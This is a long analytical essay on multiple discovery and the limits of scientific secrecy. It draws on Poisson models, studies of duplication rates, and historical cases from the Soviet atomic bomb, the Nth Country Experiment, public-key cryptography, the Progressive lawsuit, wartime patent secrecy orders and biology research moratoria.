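Merton wrote that historians know which scientists solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people, and of what ability, are needed to make a solution likely within a given time. If fewer people work on a problem, he warned, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He was arguing against funding agencies that wanted to save money by paying only one group to work on each problem. The same reasoning implies that people who want to delay a discovery can do so by reducing the number of groups working on it.

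### A model with chance in it

A simple way to model multiple discovery is to treat it as luck. Suppose that many researchers work independently, and that each has a small chance of discovering any particular idea in a given period, say ten years. If an idea gets μ discoverers on average, the share of ideas with exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−μ) × μ^*k* / *k*!, where e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson distribution, which Merton used as his model of multiple discovery.

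Take an average of one discoverer per idea, so μ = 1.

| Number of discoverers | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

If 100 ideas are within reach and each has one discoverer on average, researchers miss 37 of them. A historian sees only the 63 that somebody found, and 26 of those, or 42%, had more than one discoverer. From so many repeated discoveries, the historian could easily conclude that discovery is inevitable, because the 37 missed ideas are not in any archive.

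A scientist deciding whether to hold something back faces different odds. These 100 ideas have 100 discoverers in total. Of these, 37 are the only discoverer of their idea and 63 have at least one co-discoverer, so if one discoverer keeps quiet, there is a 63% chance that someone else finds the same thing within the period. In general, this chance is 1 − e^(−μ), which is about 10% when μ is 0.1 and 95% when μ is 3.

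The model can therefore support almost any view of restraint, depending on the average. Choosing between these views requires counting ordinary discoveries as well as famous ones.

### How often researchers duplicate each other

Several groups have tried to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery, and Matt Clancy collects their results in *How common is independent discovery?* The oldest is a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, who in the spring of 1966 asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. It had happened to 63% at least once and to 16% more than once. He also asked about their current project, and 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to it. If people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about twice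 that, or roughly 2.5%.

The 63% and the 2.5% can both be true because a career contains many projects. A scientist who takes on forty, each with a 2.5% chance of being too late, has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. Scientists can therefore remember being beaten, and reasonably fear it, even though nobody else is about to finish the great majority of their projects.

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein avoided this problem by using database records from structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and normally deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a shared database that keeps it confidential until publication. The deposits therefore show when two teams independently solved closely related proteins, including cases where one team heard about the other only afterwards. Between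 1999 and 2017, this happened for 2.9% of proteins. In the Poisson model, that corresponds to an average of only about 0.06 discoverers per idea, so if a team had quietly dropped its protein, there would have been about a 6% chance that another team was finishing it too.

Painter and colleagues instead searched papers in evolutionary medicine from 2007 to 2011 for technical terms new to the field. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another discipline. Later papers kept using 3,488 of these terms, and for 197 of them, or 5.6%, more than one paper had introduced the term in the same year. Some of those cases came from a single author publishing twice, so Clancy thinks the real rate is probably nearer 2% or 3%.

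Two other counts are far lower. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, or a few for every ten thousand papers. This figure is a minimum, and perhaps far below the true number, because his method can only detect a pair if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have met those conditions.

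Patents give a rate of 0.02%. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to whoever invented something first, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years. Interference was a formal legal dispute, so this count too probably misses many duplicates.

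Clancy also makes a rough estimate, based on rejected patent applications, that later inventors may reinvent up to 8% of patented inventions over ten years. He puts little weight on it because some of those applicants had probably seen the original and copied it badly, while other people who could have reinvented it searched the records first and gave up. There is better evidence that secrecy causes some duplication. When the American patent office began to publish applications after eighteen months, instead of waiting for a decision that could take years, the number of later applications that clashed with a pending one fell by 5% to 15%.

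None of these studies measures exactly how likely another group is to make a discovery during the years that a scientist withholds it. They mostly record whether two groups finished at about the same time, and the best of them agree that the chance of this is a few per cent for an ordinary piece of research.

### From a yearly chance to a delay

Suppose a researcher abandons an idea, and each year afterwards there is a 3% chance that someone else publishes it. The chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54%. Clancy concludes that for most papers and patents, if the original had never appeared, probably nobody else would have produced the same work within two decades. The 3% annual chance may be too high, because it assumes that a project takes a year. If 3% is instead the chance over a two-year project, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within twenty years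 rises to 74%.

Let *p* be the chance of rediscovery in any one year, and *T* the average wait in years. The wait lasts at least one year. With probability 1 − *p*, nobody has found the idea by the end of that year, and the average remaining wait is again *T*. So *T* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*T*, which gives *T* = 1/*p*.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Still unfound after 5 years | Still unfound after 20 years | Average wait |
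|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 100 years |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 33 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 10 years |
| 30% | 17% | Under 0.1% | 3.3 years |

If ideas each have a 10% chance of being found in any given year, the average wait is ten years. But about one in ten is found in the first year, and slightly more than half are found within seven. The average is higher because a few ideas stay undiscovered for a very long time.

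A bigger difficulty is that the yearly chance of discovery may change. It can rise as instruments improve and answers to related questions make the problem easier. If the chance starts at 3% and doubles every five years, only 8% of ideas are still undiscovered after twenty years, compared with 54% at a steady 3%. The chance could also fall if researchers in the field move on to other questions. Clancy mentions both possibilities but has no data to choose between them. For a weapon-related discovery in an active field, a rising chance seems the safer assumption, so the longest waits in the table are probably too long.

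### Important ideas draw a crowd

These rates describe discoveries picked at random, but the discoveries people want to restrain are almost always important ones, which other researchers also want to make.

Hill and Stein directly tested whether more promising proteins attract more research groups. They predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only what any scientist could have known before starting, such as whether humans have the protein and how many papers already existed on it. Proteins with higher predicted citations drew many more groups, and the most popular cluster of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved independently averaged 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

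Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being discovered each year, instead of 3%. The 10% is an illustration, not a measurement. At that rate, only 12% of such ideas would still be undiscovered after twenty years, far fewer than at 3%. He concludes that science would probably still reach its most important ideas without any one discoverer, but could miss lesser ones.

Many researchers pursue a discovery when they can see in advance that it would be important. If its importance becomes clear only afterwards, very few people may have been looking for it. Pievani distinguishes races to solve a defined problem, such as the structure of DNA, from discoveries that nobody was looking for, and warns that hindsight makes the accidental ones seem inevitable.

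Within five years, nuclear physics produced both a discovery that was missed for years and one that several teams made almost at once. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but they thought they had made new heavy elements. Nobody recognised fission until December 1938. Every nuclear physicist could then see that the next step was to check whether fission released neutrons, and three teams found them within about three months. Leo Szilard was asking for silence at this stage, when it was least likely to last. Otto Hahn's group might have gained a longer delay by keeping fission itself secret, but they would have had to see the danger before anyone had shown that a chain reaction was possible.

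The number of groups also determines how long one of them can delay a discovery by stopping. Suppose that ten groups are working on a problem and that each has a 3% chance of solving it in any year. Together they have a 26% chance, and the average wait is 3.8 years. If one group stops, the wait grows to 4.2 years, a delay of about four months. If five stop, it grows to about seven years. If there are only two groups and one stops, the average wait grows from 17 years to 33.

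These sums treat all groups as equally good, which they aren't. Merton thought that other scientists would eventually make the discoveries a genius makes, but that it would take a considerable number of them. If he was right, one exceptional scientist who abstains can slow a field much more than an ordinary one would.

### Are breakthroughs different?

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on the most important discoveries. To find breakthroughs among more than forty million journal articles, they used a score called the disruption index. It compares three groups of later papers: those that cite the article but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite only the references. The score is the size of the first group minus the second, divided by the total of all three. If 80 later papers cite only the article, 20 cite both, and 100 cite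 only the references, the score is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. A high score suggests that an article has replaced the work it built on.

They selected 12,564 articles with a score above 0.2 and at least 100 citations. They treated two of these articles as a possible multiple discovery if both had the same most-cited reference, since both had displaced the same predecessor. One example is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in the 1930s separately built on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof.

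A few predecessors were displaced by far more articles than the Poisson model predicts. With an average of one discoverer per idea, the model predicts six or more discoverers for only about one idea in 1,700. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Merton's 264 historical cases, in a collection of 1,434 that the psychologist Dean Simonton spent a decade assembling, and in the Protein Data Bank.

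They conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, but a long tail also appears if researchers crowd onto a few ideas. If ten of 100 ideas attract an average of 9.1 discoverers each and the other ninety attract an average of only 0.1, the overall average is still one, as in the earlier example. Researchers then find almost every one of the ten popular ideas several times over and miss about 81 of the other ninety. Hill and Stein observed this kind of crowding in research on proteins.

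The method also has weaknesses. Two articles can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues reply that 62% of high-scoring articles share a field with the reference they displaced, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But their scheme has only 292 fields, one of which covers all of molecular biology, so articles in the same field may report very different results. Their examples are also not all independent discoveries. They present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix of DNA independently in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had relied on Franklin's X-ray measurements to build their model.

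Another problem pushes the count in the opposite direction. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the index can hide simultaneous breakthroughs. Suppose two teams publish the same breakthrough, and every later paper cites both papers and nothing older. Each of the two papers scores 1, the maximum. But if one of them also cites the other, its score drops to −1, the minimum, because every later paper now cites both it and one of its references.

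Kim and colleagues built an alternative measure that uses the wider network of citations. The ten landmark papers on which it disagreed most with the old index each belonged to a breakthrough spread over several papers, though in some cases the same authors wrote those papers. Nobel Prize papers also kept their high disruption scores when Kim and colleagues shuffled citations at random while holding each paper's number of citations and references fixed. So a high score on the old index may reflect heavy citation as much as a genuine breakthrough.

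The evidence still favours the view that important discoveries have more than one discoverer much more often than ordinary ones do. This evidence comes from patents, proteins and Hagstrom's survey, in which the most cited scientists were the most likely to have been beaten to a discovery. It does not establish that important discoveries are inevitable, especially within any particular decade.

### When scientists cannot read each other's work

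If discoveries don't depend on particular researchers, two scientific communities that lose contact should keep making the same ones. Wars that cut off contact between scientists have provided some rough tests of this.

During the First World War, scientists on each side received enemy journals more than a year late and stopped meeting scientists from the other side at conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the share of citations going to the other side fell by 85%. They also translated the titles of papers into English and measured how similar each was to the closest titles from either side. Before 1914, American titles were about as similar to titles from Germany and its allies as to other American titles. The similarity to enemy titles then declined every year until the war ended. It stopped declining when the journals began to circulate again, but did not fully recover.

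Two groups of scientists with the same training began to choose different questions almost immediately after they were isolated from each other, which counts against the strongest form of the inevitability claim. But wartime governments may have wanted different things from their scientists. The study also relied on titles, which indicate topics and not results, so it cannot show whether the groups would have found different answers to the same question.

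Soviet and American mathematicians were separated for much longer during the Cold War. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold developed whole areas of mathematics in Moscow that Americans worked on comparatively little. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been unable to solve one problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he took the problem to a Soviet colleague and found that the Soviets had done a great deal of work on such problems.

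Twenty years is a long time for a whole country's mathematicians to miss something, but Clancy is cautious about this evidence. Soviet ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics when they arrived, since total output and citations changed little. The most important results may have already crossed the border, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the hundred most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American equivalent. This would be close to a direct test of whether important ideas are inevitable.

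Reactor physics is the closest case to weapons research, because the isolated groups were all working on the same problem. Weart's *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977) traces the history of the four-factor formula, an elementary piece of theory that helps physicists judge from four quantities whether a reactor will sustain a chain reaction. Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered the formula independently at least six times during the war, so for this piece of theory secrecy achieved almost nothing.

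But having the formula made less difference than one might expect. The groups used it in very different ways: usually they ignored it, and only two groups integrated it with their experiments. A government that had kept the formula secret would not have kept it from anybody, and most of its rivals would have gained very little from having it. Counts of multiple discoveries leave out how the groups used the formula, because they record only that there were six discoveries.

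### The same question, the same answer

Philosophers debate a related question, whether science had to turn out as it did. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* gives Ian Hacking's definition of contingentism, on which a field could have developed differently and been just as successful as the real one, yet incompatible with it in some nontrivial way. Inevitabilists deny this. Multiple discoveries look like excellent evidence for inevitabilism, because if people who have never met keep reaching the same result, the nature of the world seems to determine that result.

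Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) argues that multiple discoveries don't show that science had only one possible path. Two scientists who work independently of each other may still be influenced by what their field already believes. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both read Thomas Malthus on population. People who learn the same theories and use the same instruments will often reach the same conclusion, whether their field is on the only possible path or one of many. There might have been a successful physics without quarks or a biology without genes, and scientists in those traditions would have had multiple discoveries of their own.

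The possibility that physics could have succeeded without quarks offers little hope to anyone who wants to prevent a weapon. Physicists would still have had to account for the fact that uranium splits and releases energy, and engineers might have built a bomb while describing it in quite different terms.

Measure for Measure states the inevitabilist thesis as the claim that any successful investigation of the same subject will reach basically the same result. This claim applies only if people investigate, so someone can accept it completely and still think that an agreement not to investigate might work. The harder problem is that a harmless question can lead to a dangerous result. McMillan and Abelson, for example, were trying to identify a puzzling radioactive substance from uranium experiments when they found neptunium, the first step towards plutonium.

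## How long can a discovery be kept secret from capable rivals?

Historians can measure lead time only if they know when both the first group and its rival made the discovery. The table lists five such cases, all from nuclear weapons or cryptography.

| Discovery | First group | Next group | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, tested July 1945 | Soviet Union, tested August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
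| Hydrogen bomb of the modern type | United States, tested November 1952 | Soviet Union, tested November 1955 | 3 years |
| The idea of a cipher that needs no shared secret key | GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, published November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical cipher of that kind | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
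| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, published 1990 | About 16 years |

These cases probably understate how long secrets last, because the table leaves out any secret that no rival rediscovered. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, mentions two American patent applications on cryptography from the Second World War that stayed secret until 2000, though nobody outside the agencies concerned can say how long they were worth keeping secret.

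Lead time is also different from the delay that secrecy causes. If the Americans had published every document they had in August 1945, the Soviet Union would still have needed years to build reactors. Secrecy accounts only for how much later the Soviet test came than it would have if everything had been published, and historians have to guess when that would have been.

### The Soviet bomb

American officials and scientists disagreed about how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran the government's wartime research, advised the Secretary of War that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. The Franck Report, which Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago signed in June 1945, gave a similar figure. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might take as long as twenty years, partly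 because he believed it had little good uranium ore. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date. It repeated that estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test.

Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists were nearly right, but they did not know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was spying for the Soviet Union. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Soviet intelligence learned of the Western research as early as September 1941. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Fuchs handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it were excellent physicists, and Stalin gave them top priority, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original.

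The four years therefore show how long a capable rival needed when secrecy about the design had failed. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project. If he is right, keeping out Fuchs and the other spies would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years at most.

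Much of the four years went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. The first Soviet reactor built for that purpose did not start until June 1948. Uranium was also scarce, but in 1945 Soviet teams found about a hundred tons of uranium compounds in defeated Germany. Yuli Khariton, the chief bomb designer, recalled Igor Kurchatov telling him that this had saved about a year. The uranium may therefore have shortened the project by a good fraction of the amount that spying did.

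Hiroshima mattered mainly because of its effect on Stalin. Soviet physicists already knew from spies that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but the spies' reports might have been a trick, and the Soviet project was small. The destruction of the city proved that the bomb was real. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, and gave it enormous resources.

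The Smyth Report, which appeared the same month, probably made less difference. Soviet engineers who were not allowed to see the stolen documents learned from it which methods of making the explosive material had worked. But it left out how the Nagasaki bomb worked, which Fuchs had already told the Soviets.

Fuchs could not have given away the hydrogen bomb in the same way, because British police arrested him in February 1950, about a year before the Americans found the design that worked. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb of the same general type only three years after the United States did. Soviet physicists maintained that they had found the idea themselves, but by then they knew from the American success that such a bomb was possible, as they had with the atomic bomb.

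### What outsiders could work out

A rival without spies can also try to reconstruct a secret from what is already public. In the autumn of 1945, nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania tried this with the atomic bomb. They had worked on radar during the war and were not experts in the subject. They had no connection with the Manhattan Project, so they had no legal duty to keep its secrets. They gave each other seminars based on prewar papers and the Smyth Report, and turned their notes into a book. Physics Today describes the book as an argument that secrecy was futile.

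One chapter outlined the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. When the manuscript reached Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, the new director, saw that reviewers could not tell the authors which sentences to cut without revealing which guesses were correct. He urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work.

Groves wanted the section removed. William Hutchinson, who ran the project's declassification office, accused the group of having seen secret reports, since they had used the word "implosion", which was taboo among people who worked on the bomb. William Stephens, the group's leader, replied that the word was in Webster's dictionary. The group eventually dropped the section, and the book appeared in late 1948, but hardly anyone noticed it.

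Hutchinson explained that the War Department wanted potential enemies to work the idea out for themselves instead of reading it in American books. But Fuchs had given it to the Soviet Union before the Pennsylvania seminars began. The government kept the idea classified until 1951, then declassified it so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who were on trial for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

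William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the bomb on the flight to Hiroshima, suspected that the Pennsylvania group had tried out its guesses on friends from Los Alamos and watched how they reacted, since someone who refuses to answer a question can still reveal the answer by looking surprised. He had no proof, and Stephens could point to public sources.

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, guarded against this when it ran a similar test. Analysts in the 1960s used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might be next to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon without secret information or experience of such weapons.

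The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another recent PhD, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left before the end. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about their work. The participants could use any unclassified publication and get help with computer calculations, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", according to a report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory.

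Dobson and Selden completed their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended in April 1967 with what they called a hypothetical test. Nobody built the device, so the laboratory judged it on paper. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

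This is good evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy about design could not hold back a competent state for long. But Frank said at one briefing that he doubted just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of later publications on related subjects. The experiment therefore shows how much of the secret was left in 1964, which was less than in 1945.

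Three years is not necessarily the minimum. Two critics at the time, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, observed that the physicists had chosen a problem that appealed to them as scientists, while a government might care more about quick results. But a government would also have had to make the plutonium, which would have taken far more people than the two or three who worked on the design. The report estimated that the plant would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

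### Secrets that need no factory

The atomic bomb is a difficult case for measuring the effect of secrecy, because so much of rivals' delay came from building factories. Cryptography is a simpler case, because once someone has the idea for a new cipher, a few people with a computer can use it.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments sent keys by courier. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ showed that sharing a secret key was unnecessary in principle. In his scheme, now called public-key cryptography, the recipient has two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it. Ellis had no practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in November 1973. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson described a related way of exchanging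 keys in January 1974. GCHQ kept all this work secret.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea in November 1976, with a method for agreeing on a key over an open line. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical cipher, now called RSA, that was essentially the same as Cocks's. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had begun working on the same problem in 1974 without knowing about the others.

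GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for twenty-seven years, until December 1997, but outside researchers arrived at the same idea less than seven years after GCHQ did. GCHQ apparently made little use of its lead because the necessary computing was still expensive.

IBM's secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s the company designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 the designers knew about an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that could break many ciphers. The attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and studies how the differences affect the coded text. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, it agreed not to explain how it had chosen the design.

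Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the attack in 1990 and found that IBM's cipher resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, confirmed in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1994 that the resistance was deliberate.

The general attack on ciphers stayed secret for sixteen years, and the solution to sharing keys for less than seven. One possible reason is that everyone who used ciphers knew that sharing keys was a nuisance, so Diffie and Merkle had a definite problem to solve, while outsiders had no comparable reason to suspect that a general attack existed. But this explanation rests on two cases, and IBM's published cipher did contain a clue, because its designers had plainly chosen some of its parts by rules they would not disclose.

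Keeping the attack secret also did some harm. IBM's silence led some academics to suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher, when IBM had strengthened it against the attack. Other designers did not know they had to defend against it. FEAL, a cipher that Japanese engineers introduced in 1987, turned out to be badly vulnerable.

All these dates measure the lead over researchers who published their work. If Soviet cryptographers discovered either method in the 1970s, they had the same reasons as the British and Americans to keep it secret, and the lead over them may have been much shorter.

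### Can the law make an idea secret?

GCHQ and IBM could tell their own employees to keep quiet, but the American government claims a wider power over information about nuclear weapons. Normally an official must decide to classify information, and the government controls it through employees and others trusted with it. Under the "born secret" rule, information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it until the government releases it. Congress kept this rule when it replaced the 1946 Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

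The Nth Country physicists worked under this rule. They used only public sources, but the laboratory gave them security clearances and treated their questions as secret, because the law would classify whatever they designed.

It was less clear whether the law could silence private citizens who had never seen a classified document. The 1946 law referred to "all data" and set penalties up to death for mishandling it, but did not specify whether it covered private work. For decades the government mostly followed Bradbury's advice not to comment, and few people tested the rule. In the 1970s several college students worked out bomb designs to show that nuclear materials needed better protection, but agreed to censor themselves.

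In 1979 Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, claiming to explain the principle of the hydrogen bomb. He had pieced it together from public sources and conversations. The Department of Energy declared that the article contained restricted data and went to court. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. He weighed the harm to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the possibility of nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it.

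The injunction lasted less than six months. The appeal judges were sceptical that what Morland had derived from readily available information could be a secret. On 16 September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article.

In a chapter on nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the lawsuit backfired. It drew attention to Morland's guesses, in effect confirmed some of them, and made collecting such information a cause for civil libertarians. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified report on hydrogen bombs on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library.

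The government abandoned the case, so the appeal court never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to private work. The rule is still law. It binds people with clearances and can deter publishers, but the *Progressive* case suggests that it is weak against a determined author who has no clearance. The case also came too late to keep the hydrogen bomb from the most capable rivals, because the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested one by 1979.

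### What secrecy costs an economy

The scientists who opposed secrecy in 1945 predicted that it would damage American research. Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, used patents from the Second World War to measure part of the damage.

In July 1940, Congress authorised the patent office to suspend patent applications and order the inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. By mid-June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering about one in every 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. Nearly all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945.

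Gross compared secret patents from each year with public ones from the same year and field, and checked whether the difference changed as the period of secrecy became shorter. The period varied because secrecy ended in 1945 regardless of when it had begun. An invention made secret in 1941 might stay hidden for four years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed hidden for only months. A simple comparison of secret and public patents would not have worked because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Gross excluded patents from the Manhattan Project, which mostly stayed secret after 1945.

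Longer secrecy reduced later use. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, which had been secret for longer. Gross found no such pattern for inventions that officials had considered making secret but left public, which makes it less likely that something other than secrecy explains the difference. The difference appeared in patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then faded. He interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. People still built on the original ideas, but later than they would have without the secrecy.

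He found no effect on citations for inventions by government contractors, possibly because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and firms without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, so the fall in patents may overstate the fall in invention.

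To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms that had first appeared in patent titles during the war. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. The search covered only one company, and customers may have been able to buy substitutes.

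The orders seem to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped. This suggests that the inventions stayed out of print, though general wartime censorship may have helped. It does not show whether German or Japanese engineers had the same ideas, or whether the delay affected the war. Gross also gives no overall figure for the lost inventions, so his study cannot establish whether the policy was worthwhile.

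Secrecy orders must do much less harm in peacetime, because the patent office issues fewer of them. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 among 5.8 million applications, about one in 5,000.

### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

Even if written secrets eventually get out, the skills needed to use them might remain scarce. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that people could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons by ceasing to practise the skills needed to make them. Tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, so it could be lost even though textbooks would survive. If designers trained no successors for perhaps two generations, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to repeat something like the original invention.

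Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because turning the physics into a working object was much harder than expected. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs did not replace human judgement, and the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers left. The last part of the evidence is that the Soviet Union, even with Fuchs's description, took longer to copy the American bomb than the United States had taken to build it, and Britain also took longer.

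The British case complicates their argument. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, so Britain had some of the tacit knowledge that the Soviet Union lacked, but it tested its first bomb in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Money, priority and the supply of plutonium must explain much of the difference, and they could explain much of the Soviet delay as well. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, lists explosive material, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large project among the things a country needs besides tacit knowledge. It is therefore hard to tell from the history of copying whether a country was delayed by a shortage of skill or by a shortage of these other things.

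The Nth Country Experiment is another objection, since three beginners produced a credible design without contact with experienced designers. Their success fits Oppenheimer's guess about how few people were needed for the theory, but because they never had to build the design, it doesn't show how many would be needed for the engineering. Frank himself told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

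MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a country rebuilding the bomb would know from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task was. It could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, which would survive nuclear disarmament. They also could not rule out that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly, as South Africa's small programme did to some extent.

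An accident has since given their idea some support. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the nuclear weapons agency had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material used in an old warhead. The agency had kept few records of production in the 1980s, and almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left. It spent $69 million on the problem and delayed the refurbishment of the warheads, but it learned to make the material again. A state with working laboratories and a large budget could recover a lost skill within years.

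Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. A state would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions that support its weapons. The time needed to rebuild all this would give other countries a chance to notice and respond. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail.

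## Have moratoria in biology worked?

A moratorium stops research before there is a result to keep secret. Biologists have tried this several times since the 1970s. Governments have used a weaker version, refusing to fund certain work but leaving it legal.

| Case | Who asked for the stop | What it covered | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Eleven American scientists | Some experiments that combine genes from different species | July 1974 to February 1975 | Agreement on safety rules |
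| Embryonic stem cells | President George W. Bush | US federal money for work on new cell lines | August 2001 to March 2009 | An order by President Obama |
| Bird flu | 39 flu researchers | Experiments that make bird flu spread more easily among mammals | January 2012 to January 2013 | The researchers' own decision |
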